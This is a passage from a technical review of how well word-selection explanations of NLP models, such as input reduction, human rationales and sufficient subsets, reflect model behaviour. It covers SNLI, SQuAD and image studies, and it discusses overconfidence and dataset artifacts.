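| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The model's selections were therefore useful, but only when they were long enough. Most earlier work on these reviews had used 10 to 30% of the text, while Shen and colleagues estimate that people stop benefiting much from longer selections at about 40%. Very short selections can even mislead. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a selection keeps "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it.

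The two-point gap at 10% is too small to show that the shortest rationales are worse than random words, so it is safer to conclude that they were no better. The statistically significant difference that Shen and colleagues report is in which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

The study used one model and one kind of text, so the 40% figure may not apply elsewhere. The reviews average 774 words and punctuation marks, so the 10% rationales had more than 70, yet people reading them did only a little better than chance. SQuAD questions are much shorter, and 10% of one is a single word.

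### The words people mark themselves

Researchers can have people select the important words, rather than testing a model's selection on people. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. One of them, e-SNLI, adds marked words and written explanations to the SNLI pairs. To create it, Camburu and colleagues showed workers the premise, hypothesis and correct label, and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential. The workers already knew the answer, so they were picking reasons for it, which isn't quite the same as picking enough words for someone else to find it.

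*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that people marked on average about 5 of the 21 words in a pair. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that people marked a lower share, 18%, and that many of the marked words were verbs, nouns and adjectives. Input reduction often leaves words such as "did" and "are" instead. People also agree fairly well about what to mark. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, DeYoung and colleagues measured 0.743 between single workers and the majority of three. This figure is somewhat inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority.

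A person can often understand these words when a model handles them poorly. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down on it in the hypothesis. Workers marked only those two words, and a reader can see that they conflict. When Carton and colleagues gave a model only the marked words, its confidence in its original answer fell by 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opposite happened when the Tesla question was cut to "did". Across e-SNLI, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept much of its confidence when given only the marked words, but its accuracy dropped significantly.

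On five of six datasets, RoBERTa kept less of its confidence than simpler, less accurate models did when the input was cut down to the words people had marked as reasons. Part of the difference may be that a model with little confidence to begin with can't lose much.

Models did better with human selections when people marked whole sentences. In MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true, and people mark the two to four sentences needed to decide. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, gave BERT only the marked sentences and the question. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74% without retraining, presumably because the distracting sentences were gone and the remaining text still looked normal. On e-SNLI, where people mark scattered words, accuracy fell.

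After further training that included the marked e-SNLI words, BERT's accuracy on them was close to 100%. Carton and colleagues attributed this to the marking rules, which differed by label and so leaked information about it. For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could mark only the hypothesis. A pair with nothing marked in the premise must therefore be neutral, whatever the marked words mean. A person who knew the rules could also identify neutral pairs this way, so even a perfect human score on the marked words wouldn't prove that they made sense.

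The evidence that marked words are enough for people is better for passages. In *PALRACE* (2021), several people marked individual words in reading comprehension passages, and behavioural tests confirmed that those words were enough to answer the questions.

### Highlights as a help in checking answers

Most users see highlights on top of the full text, and they often want to know whether the answer is right. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted large language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in their answer that used them. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct, in up to two minutes each. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

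| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right verdicts when the model was correct | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Right verdicts when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights made people faster and more inclined to accept the model's answer. Their accuracy rose by 5.66 points when the answer was right but fell by 17.38 points when it was wrong, so highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect models to do better than that in practice. Individual students varied a lot, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The models also chose their own highlights, which may not have marked the facts the answer depended on.

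Accurate highlights seem to matter when people have no other information. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, the accuracy of people's predictions fell from 69% to 54% when only 70% of the heatmap covered the right region.

Whole sentences may also help more than single words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well explanations helped one language model predict another's answers to altered questions. Among explanations that pointed to important parts of the input, those that pointed to sentences helped most. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in place of people can bypass the explanations, so the result may not hold for people.

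*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested people on checking AI-generated answers against a document. Some got passages retrieved from the document, some got explanations written by a language model, and some got only the document. Both aids saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but people may do better with the whole document for more complex checks.

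## When a set of words is enough for the model

Most reduced inputs are enough for the model, which gives the same answer from the remaining words alone, but not enough for a person. Researchers can test whether a set of words is enough for the model by deleting the other words, though many replace them with something else instead. They also measure how much of the model's confidence remains. The same words can pass one of these tests and fail another.

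### Enough but not needed

DeYoung and colleagues wrote the two usual checks on a heatmap as formulas. If x is the input, r is the set of highlighted words and m is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when given only the highlighted words. Its comprehensiveness score should be high. Either score can be negative, as can the importance of a single word.

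Suppose a model is given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch", and answers "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence is 0.85 when the hypothesis is cut to "a couch", and 0.80 when it is cut to the other words, "The pets are sitting on". The sufficiency of "a couch" is therefore 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The two words are enough for the answer, but removing them lowers the model's confidence only slightly, since "sitting" also contradicts "running". A reader who saw only "a couch" highlighted might wrongly conclude that the answer depended on it.

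Words can also be needed without being enough. With the same premise, removing "not" from "The dogs are not outside" turns a contradiction into an entailment, but "not" alone gives a model almost no information for its prediction.

Reduced inputs can have very good or very bad sufficiency scores. The model still gives its original answer to the last Broncos question, "did practice Super ?", but the score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is very poor. The Tesla question cut to "did" scores −0.13, which would normally indicate an excellent explanation.

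As the QuickBooks question suggested, the words that are enough to keep an answer may not be all the words the model used. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model judges whether a string of digits has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to keep the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest sufficient set returns one 8. But De Cao and colleagues had evidence that their model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked but had the wrong goal, and that anyone who wants to find the words the model used should define "used" and search for words that fit that definition.

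DeYoung and colleagues applied both formulas to a BERT-based model on e-SNLI. They ranked the words in each pair by importance, kept or removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the results.

| How they ranked the words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| Attention | 0.583 | 0.105 |
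| At random | 0.487 | 0.081 |

LIME fits a simple model to the big model's answers on many altered copies of one input. Attention is the set of weights the model uses to combine the words in its input. The model kept less of its confidence when given only the words with the most attention than when given random words, and it lost a good deal even with LIME's top words. It usually loses little confidence on reduced inputs, probably because input reduction checks every removal on the model, whereas nothing corrects a ranking fixed in advance. The rankings also covered both the premise and the hypothesis.

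### Three definitions of "enough"

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier work on sufficient subsets by what replaces the words outside the subset. All three of its definitions keep the words in the set S in place, put fillers z in the other positions, and require the model's answer to stay the same. We can apply each definition to "a couch" in "The pets are sitting on a couch", which leaves five positions to fill and keeps the premise whole.

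A baseline sufficient subset keeps the answer with one particular filler:

answer(x_S; z) = answer(x) for one chosen z

BERT's general training often used the mask token as a placeholder for a hidden word, so it is the natural replacement for the removed words. The hypothesis becomes five mask tokens followed by "a couch". If the model still predicts "contradiction", the two words are enough when mask tokens fill the gaps, but they might not be enough with five commas instead.

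A probabilistic sufficient subset keeps the answer most of the time when the fillers are random:

Pr[answer(x_S; z) = answer(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with z drawn from a chosen distribution

One draw might produce "seven under guitar yellow quickly a couch". If δ is 0.05, "a couch" is enough only if the model predicts "contradiction" for at least 95% of such strings. If it does so for 88%, "a couch" is not enough, but it would be if δ were 0.15.

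A robust sufficient subset keeps the answer with every filler in a permitted range:

answer(x_S; z) = answer(x) for all permitted z

If any English word is allowed, one way to fill the gaps is "The dogs are nowhere near a couch", which follows from the premise. A model that classifies this sentence correctly changes its answer to "entailment", so "a couch" is not enough. Under this version of the definition, a model that interprets sentences more accurately will tend to need more words, because a few new words can often reverse the meaning of a sentence.

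Bassan and colleagues use a narrower range, in which the numbers that represent the other words may change only slightly. The numbers for "The pets are sitting on" would then stay close to their original values, so "a couch" could easily be enough. If no change that small affected the model's answer, even an empty set of words would be enough. Their experiments with this definition all use images.

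Whether a set is enough often depends on what replaces the rest of the input. Bassan and colleagues trained networks to mark a sufficient set of words along with each answer. On SNLI, a network trained with mask tokens in place of the other words marked sets that were enough in 95.88% of cases with masks, but in only 44.81% with random words. A network trained with random words as replacements reached 95.35% with random words and 93.12% with masks, but marked 54% of the input, compared with 39% for the first network. On images of handwritten digits, sets of pixels that were enough 99.28% of the time when the other pixels changed slightly were enough only 11.82% of the time when those pixels all turned black.

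Hase and colleagues measured how much the filler matters for ordinary models. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random from SNLI pairs and from short film-review sentences, and handled the gaps in five ways:

- deleting the words and closing the gaps, as Feng and colleagues did
- putting mask tokens in the gaps
- setting the words' embeddings to zero
- leaving the words in place but blocking the model's attention to them
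- filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the answers over several fillings

All five methods were tested on inputs with the same share of words removed at random, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from how each method handled the gaps. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 points with RoBERTa on SNLI, though by only 1.61 with BERT. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens with BERT on the film reviews.

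The likely words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though they produce the most normal-looking text. Part of that gap may come from the set-up. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random cuts of each input for the other methods, but used only one cut for the likely words because the language model was so slow.

### How often the sets hold up on SNLI

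SIS (sufficient input subsets) and Anchors are two well-known methods for finding sufficient sets of words for a trained model. Anchors looks for words that almost always keep the model's answer the same when the rest of the input changes. Its software also has a version that replaces words with similar ones. Bassan and colleagues ran SIS and both versions of Anchors on a BERT model for SNLI, then replaced all the words outside each set with mask tokens or random words to check whether the answer stayed the same.

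| Method | Share of input kept | Enough with masks | Enough with random words | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% | 23 seconds |
| Anchors | 10% | 40.24% | 35.24% | 95 seconds |
| Anchors, similar words | 18% | 33.94% | 28.55% | 161 seconds |

A sentence pair has about 21 words, so SIS and Anchors kept two or three words from the two sentences combined. In most cases, those words were not enough for the model.

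The model always gives the same answer when every word in a pair is masked. With three labels, that answer would match the original one for roughly a third of the pairs. Compared with this rough baseline, SIS does better, Anchors with random words does hardly any better, and Anchors with similar words does no better.

A method that used the same test as Bassan and colleagues and returned only sets that passed would score 100%. The low scores therefore suggest that SIS and Anchors returned sets that had passed a different test, probably an easier one. A test that replaces "couch" with "sofa", for example, changes the sentence much less than one that replaces it with a mask token or "guitar".

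Masking the other words is sometimes a harder test than replacing them with random words. On long film reviews, Anchors kept only 1.12% of the text, and its sets were enough in 89.1% of cases with random words but only 39.6% with masks. SIS kept 22.57% of the text, and its sets were enough more often with masks (97.89%) than with random words (88.97%). A claim like "these five words are enough for the model" therefore has no definite meaning until we know what replaced the other words.

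### Finding the smallest set

People usually want the smallest sufficient set, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding it is very hard in general. An input of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so a 21-word SNLI pair has about two million. A 200-word review has about 10²⁷ subsets of exactly 20 words, far too many to try.

There might still be a shortcut, but the theorem makes one very unlikely, because finding the smallest sufficient set with a fixed filler is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

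The proof uses a network built to give its answer only when all the words are present or when the words present solve a certain logic puzzle. Any smaller set that keeps the answer is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find small sufficient sets would also be a fast way to solve logic puzzles.

The other two definitions are harder still, because it can be difficult to check even one set. For a robust subset, one has to rule out every permitted filling that would change the answer. For a probabilistic subset, one has to know what share of all the fillings keep it. (The technical terms are Σ₂ᴾ-complete and NPᴾᴾ-hard.)

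Finding a set that is close to the smallest is also hard. With fixed or random fillers, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest for an input of n words, for any ε > 0. If ε is 0.1 and the input has 100 words, that factor is about 63, so a method might return 63 words when one would be enough.

These theorems apply to methods that must work for every possible network, including networks built to be difficult. Bassan and colleagues point out that the theorems do not directly limit how fast a heuristic, a method without guarantees, runs in practice. The theorems also do not explain why so many of the sets that SIS and Anchors found on SNLI were not enough, since checking a set with mask tokens takes one run of the model and there are only 1,561 ways to choose one, two or three words from 21.

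Hase and colleagues compared heuristics with the best possible answer on 500 film-review sentences, which were short enough to try every subset of words. Their method starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps one word for another, keeping a swap only if it improves the score. It matched the best possible sufficiency score and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness score. But choosing sets at random and keeping the best one did almost as well, so these sentences were not a demanding test.

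The swapping method helped more on longer texts. On a dataset of yes/no questions about passages of roughly 120 words, it scored 72.78 points on comprehensiveness, compared with 55.78 for random choice and 52.02 for LIME. Nobody knows how close 72.78 is to the best possible score, because there are too many subsets to check.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Suppose a search does find the smallest set that keeps the answer. There is still a problem with using it as an explanation, because an input that consists mostly of mask tokens is unlike anything in the training data. Many researchers had raised this worry, and Hase and colleagues turned it into an argument:

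1. To measure importance or sufficiency, researchers give the model inputs with some of the words missing or replaced.
2. Ordinary training does not include such inputs, so the model has had no chance to learn from data how to answer them.
3. Its answers to them therefore depend heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that its weights started from, the order of the training examples and the settings that its designers chose.
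4. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words are evidence for an answer.
5. The score is therefore not what people take it to be.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg. It means that people expect one kind of information from an explanation and get another.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, such as "excellent" or "awful". If we measure a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token, the input contains only that token, so the model gives the same answer whatever the word was. The sentiment training data never included the mask token, so it did not determine this answer.

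Suppose two copies of the model start from different random weights, and both learn to give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. By accident, one copy gives the mask token a probability of 0.80 and the other gives it 0.30. The importance of "excellent" is then 0.15 in the first copy and 0.65 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Hooker and colleagues raised an older version of the objection. A model might do worse on inputs with missing words because it lost useful information, or because the inputs differ from its training data. Hase and colleagues answer that for a single trained model, there is no need to separate these explanations. The model is fixed and only the words were replaced, so replacing them caused the change in prediction. How the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

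They still find the explanations misleading, because people want to know more than what caused one change in the output. In the invented example, masking "excellent" did lower the first copy's confidence by 0.15, but a reader would naturally and wrongly conclude that the model had learned to treat "excellent" as weak evidence.

Hase and colleagues also have evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores. On SNLI, their search found sets of words that left an ordinary BERT model 1.65 points more confident than the whole sentence pair did. For a BERT model that had also trained on cut-down inputs, the best sets it found left the model 14.16 points less confident. They explain that it is easier to find words that push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar. This supports the claim that familiarity matters, but it doesn't directly show that random starting weights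 cause the distortion.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect this of importance scores, but they did not test it. An engineer deciding whether to release a particular model may want to know exactly how it behaves on strange inputs, whatever the cause. That engineer would find it useful to learn that the model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is cut down to "did". Someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer to the full question is much more likely to be misled.

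### Other ways to measure faithfulness

One response is to remove only part of each word. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, note that removing whole words can make sufficiency and comprehensiveness inaccurate, so they also use soft versions of both, which hide part of each word's embedding depending on the word's importance. For soft sufficiency, a word with an importance of 0.9 might keep about nine tenths of the numbers in its embedding, while a word with an importance of 0.1 keeps a tenth. This avoids having to choose how many words to keep. But the model probably wasn't trained on words with half their numbers missing either, so soft scores may reduce the out-of-distribution problem without removing it.

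Dhaini and colleagues used these measures to compare explanations of sentences about women and men. Some of their sentences came in pairs, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital", where the model had to identify the subject's gender. They tested six ways of scoring words on four BERT-based models and GPT-2. All six could produce explanations that were significantly more faithful for one gender than the other, even when the models were trained only on unbiased data. An average sufficiency score for a whole dataset can hide such differences.

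The original and soft formulas are both hard to apply to free-text explanations. Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A chain of thought may mention facts that aren't in the input, so there is no fixed set of input words to keep or remove. Sun therefore evaluates highlights and chains of thought separately, and for chains of thought she also tests whether the existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. In her view, no single measure is enough for every task and kind of explanation.

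## Why the model keeps its answer

There are two main explanations for why a model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when only "did" is left of its question. One is overconfidence. The model has no good basis for its answer, but nothing in its training lowered its confidence on inputs like this. The other is dataset regularities, which are patterns that predict the answer without being a reason for it. If SQuAD questions with "did" tended to have a certain kind of answer, a model could learn this and would often be right to keep its answer.

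Both can be true of the same model, but they predict different results in four tests.

| Test | Overconfidence predicts | Dataset regularities predict |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on only part of the input | little better than guessing | much better than guessing |
| Give reduced inputs to a second model | often a different answer | usually the same answer |
| Train a new model on reduced inputs | poor accuracy on new ones | good accuracy on new ones |
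| Train the model to be less confident on reduced inputs | no loss of full-input accuracy | some loss of full-input accuracy |

Feng and colleagues knew that SNLI and VQA contain regularities, but they mainly blame overconfidence.

### Rubbish examples

They call their reduced inputs "rubbish examples", a term from research on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use it for inputs that a person would not put in any of the model's categories. They gave an image classification network random noise and counted any probability above 0.5 for any category as an error. The network made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A much simpler model that only takes weighted sums of the pixels made it on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%.

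*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network is almost always very confident on inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes weighted sums within each one. Far from the data, its raw scores and the gaps between them keep growing with distance. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Five times further out, the scores become 10, 5 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.99.

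This explains noise images better than it explains the reduced question "did". A reduced question contains ordinary words with their usual embeddings, next to an intact passage, so in that sense it isn't far from the training data. Feng and colleagues similarly note that their rubbish examples differ only slightly from valid ones, and that they can often find the word whose removal turned a valid example into rubbish, such as "Broncos".

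They also repeat the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed both rubbish examples and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) to networks being surprisingly close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linearity assumption for adversarial examples and found instead that the networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to such examples.

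Some reduced inputs also clearly have a meaning, such as "man riding", though "did" on its own does not. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) mentions Feng and colleagues' reduced questions in its survey of nonsensical text, and it separates "pure nonsense" such as "settling dog transparent" from odd sentences that people can still interpret.

### What ordinary training leaves out

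A simpler account of overconfidence starts from the training objective. Ordinary training is maximum likelihood training, which adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log f(y | x)

The sum is over the training examples, where x is a full input and y is its correct answer. No term depends directly on the model's output for "did" alone. The model still assigns probabilities to answers when given just "did", but only as a by-product of what it learned from full questions.

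Training also keeps increasing the model's confidence after it has the right answer, because raising that answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the example's loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Every question in the original SQuAD dataset has an answer in its passage, so training never includes a question for which the model should spread its probability over many spans. SNLI has a "neutral" label, but it means that the hypothesis might be true, not that the input is unreadable.

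Given only "did" and the Tesla passage, the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.91. But someone could also have asked "How much did Astor invest?", whose answer is "$100,000", or "What did Astor want Tesla to develop?", whose answer is "a new lighting system". If these and the original were the only possible questions containing "did", and equally likely, the right confidence in the model's answer would be one third.

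An ordinary calibration check on the reduced inputs could easily miss the model's overconfidence, because accuracy on them always matches accuracy on the full inputs and average confidence is about the same. The overconfidence shows only when we consider the other questions that "did" could have come from.

Overfitting is another possible cause. Guo and colleagues found that late in training, a network can lower its loss by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate on held-out data. If this growing confidence caused the short reduced inputs, a model from early in training should need more words. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and the early versions gave similar results.

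So late overfitting can't be the whole cause. But the test doesn't distinguish general overconfidence from dataset regularities. Even after the first epoch, a model has seen only full questions and may already have learned simple patterns in the words.

### One temperature for every input

The best-known remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for its simplicity. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, it divides all the raw scores z by one number T before applying the softmax:

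confidence = largest value of softmax(z / T)

T is set using a held-out dataset and is the same for every input. Dividing by T = 2 changes the SNLI scores from the first section from 3, 0.5 and −0.4 to 1.5, 0.25 and −0.2, and lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.68.

Feng and colleagues object that this adjusts all the model's confidences rather than only the wrong ones. A T that suits full questions will also lower the confidence on "did", but only as much as full questions require. A T large enough to make the confidence on "did" appropriately low would also make it too low on questions the model handles well.

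Temperature scaling has little effect on input reduction. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number T, the temperature, never changes which is largest, so the model gives every input the same answer as before, and any set of words that kept the answer still keeps it. Only the order in which words are removed could change. With two possible answers, even that stays the same, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in the same order. Leave-one-out would then produce the same reduced inputs at any temperature. With three or more answers, the removal order can change, but there is no reason to expect the remaining words to make more sense.

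*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested temperature scaling on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and birds. It used SIS to find a small set of pixels that kept the network at least 99% confident. After scaling, these sets were larger but still looked meaningless to people. Scaling cut the calibration error of one network, ResNet20, from 3.91% to 0.91%, but its average set grew only from 2.36% to 2.94% of the image. For another network, VGG16, the sets grew from 2.18% to 8.26%, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence, compared with 9,048 before.

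### Answering from half the input

Overconfidence can explain why a model is sure of an answer without good evidence, but not why it is often right when half of its input is missing. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) recall a classic result from 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone, and it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of pairs in MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Guessing would give about 33%. It should be impossible to judge whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels.

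More recent models find more of these clues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 72%. For comparison, the text model that Boufouss and colleagues trained on both sentences scored 91.6%. The models differ, but taken at face value, the hypothesis alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over guessing. (A lower figure in Mathew (2026), *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, is hard to use, because the text gives 57.7% and the results table gives 45.80%.)

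Some of the clues are single words. Proebsting and Poliak measured how strongly a word w points to a label l by

p(l | w) = number of hypotheses with w and label l / number of hypotheses with w

In one part of SNLI, 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were 93% of those containing "Nobody". Of those containing "tall", 85% were neutral, and of those containing "Humans", 95% were entailments. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker who needs a false caption can write that the people are asleep.

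Replacing the crowd workers with language models made this worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and BERT could then correctly label 86 to 96% of the new hypotheses without their premises. In GPT-4's version, "swimming" appeared 16,281 times, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions.

These results fit some reduced inputs well. "A man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping", and a model that uses only word counts could be 84% confident in a contradiction and be well calibrated. But such words are rare in SNLI. "Sleeping" appears in 1,747 of the 133,629 training pairs, and a simple classifier using only the ten most informative words barely beat always choosing the most common label. BERT's 72% depends on many weak clues across whole hypotheses, while a reduced hypothesis averages 1.5 words. The premise adds information,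 but single words seem unlikely to justify nearly the same confidence as full hypotheses, so the model is probably somewhat overconfident as well.

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that the clues exist, but not whether a model given both sentences uses them. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested this more directly by giving models uninformative premises. RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on SNLI pairs known to contain hypothesis clues than on pairs without them. On the pairs without clues, it did worse than random guessing, so the patterns it had learned led to wrong answers. Two methods that check the hypothesis against generated pictures scored close to random guessing on those pairs and showed no strong bias.

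*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference datasets, lists length as a clue alongside particular words and sentence structures. Cutting a hypothesis to one word therefore removes some clues but may also add a misleading one, its short length.

Researchers found similar shortcuts in the other two tasks. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested reading comprehension models that saw only the question or only the passage. Between 2016 and 2018, Agrawal, Goyal, Mudrakarta and their colleagues studied VQA models that answer largely from the question's wording. Feng and colleagues note that pictures are surprisingly unimportant for training a VQA model.

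These findings are harder to apply to input reduction, which keeps the picture and removes words from the question. If a VQA model answers "yellow" because "What color" questions usually have that answer, cutting those words should change the answer, but the model still answers "yellow" to "flower?". It would have to be relying on a regularity tied to the word "flower", perhaps because most training questions about flowers ask for their colour. In SQuAD, Longpre and colleagues found that BERT often kept its answer with no question at all, so in those cases something in the passage was enough. BERT may have been using a regularity in which phrases people tend to ask about, or the behaviour may have been specific to that model.

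### Two models, the same answer

Testing reduced inputs on a second model can help show whether the answers depend on patterns that different models learn or on a quirk of one model. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, produced with BiMPM, and gave them to the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design. The second model gave the same answer as BiMPM for 122 of the 150 inputs (81.3%). A model that ignored the text would match about a third of the time.

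With 150 inputs, the margin of error is about six points, so chance can't explain the agreement. But Feng and colleagues don't report how often the two models agreed on the full inputs, or on hypotheses cut at random to the same length. If they agreed 80% of the time on random cuts, the reduced inputs would be no better than random ones at producing agreement, and the agreement might come from the premise, which both models still received in full. If they agreed only 45% of the time on random cuts, input reduction would have found words that strongly affect both models' answers.

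The result favours dataset regularities as the explanation, but not decisively. Two models trained on the same pairs could also share a flaw, such as answering "contradiction" to any input that is a single verb. Agreement on the answer also doesn't show that the second model was confident.

Images gave nearly the opposite result. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one ResNet18 network, which still classified the images with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, reached 25.8%, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. The pixels were therefore enough mostly because of something specific to the first trained network. Words may transfer better because every model trained on SNLI is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand common words, while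 the same set of 50 scattered pixels hardly ever recurs.

### Training on what is left

Carter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their remnants contain real regularities. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an input that mean nothing to a person. Unlike ordinary overfitting, overinterpretation need not lower test accuracy. If the meaningless parts also predict the class in new images from the same source, a model that relies on them will do well on the test.

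To check this, they kept only the 5% of pixels that one network needed most in each training and test image, and set the rest to zero. Then they trained new networks on these reduced images alone. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network | Full images | Same network, 5% of pixels | New networks trained on those pixels | New networks trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
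| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

Four people who saw 100 of the remnants classified 19.2% correctly, compared with roughly 94% for people on full images. The new networks lost almost no accuracy, which seems to show that a twentieth of the pixels contains nearly everything a classifier needs, even though people can't read them.

This argument has a flaw, though. The first network chose the pixels that supported its own answer, which was usually right. A new network could learn to infer that answer from the pixels' positions alone, whatever their colours. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem for tests that retrain a model on masked images. In their example, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image.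 If an explanation method masks out the object, a new network can get the right answer from which side is blank.

They split the information that a masked image x′ gives about the class C into three terms, with M for the shape of the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I measures how much information one variable provides about another. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information the mask's shape provides by itself, and the third is what the shape would add for someone who has already seen the masked image. When all the hidden pixels have one reserved value, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the third term is zero and all the information from the shape counts towards the result.

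Carter and colleagues' results fit this kind of leak. ResNet20 networks trained on pixels chosen by ResNet18 reached 94.88% accuracy, which is better than ResNet20 does on full images (92.52%) and very close to ResNet18's own accuracy. ResNet18 networks trained on pixels chosen by ResNet20 fell to 92.53%, almost exactly ResNet20's accuracy. The new networks seem to have learned the answers of whichever network chose the pixels. This isn't proof, because a better network might also choose more informative pixels.

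Random pixels can't leak the answer this way, so they are cleaner evidence. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels classified about half of the images correctly, five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a network trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.53% accuracy, compared with 77.21% for a network trained and tested on full images. Small, scattered parts of an image therefore carry information about its class, though less than the first result suggested.

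Carter and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues did not test whether their reduced inputs reflect patterns in the dataset. A text version of the experiment would have the same encoding problem, in which the choice of words gives away the answer. If BiMPM usually kept a verb when it answered "contradiction", a new classifier could learn to label lone verbs as contradictions, even if that pattern didn't hold in SNLI in general.

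### If "did" really predicted the answer

Suppose SQuAD's question writers had used "did" mostly when the answer was the last phrase of the passage. In the Tesla passage, that phrase is "Colorado Springs experiments". A model could learn to answer with the last phrase whenever it saw "did". Suppose also that this rule worked 95% of the time, both in training and on new questions by the same writers.

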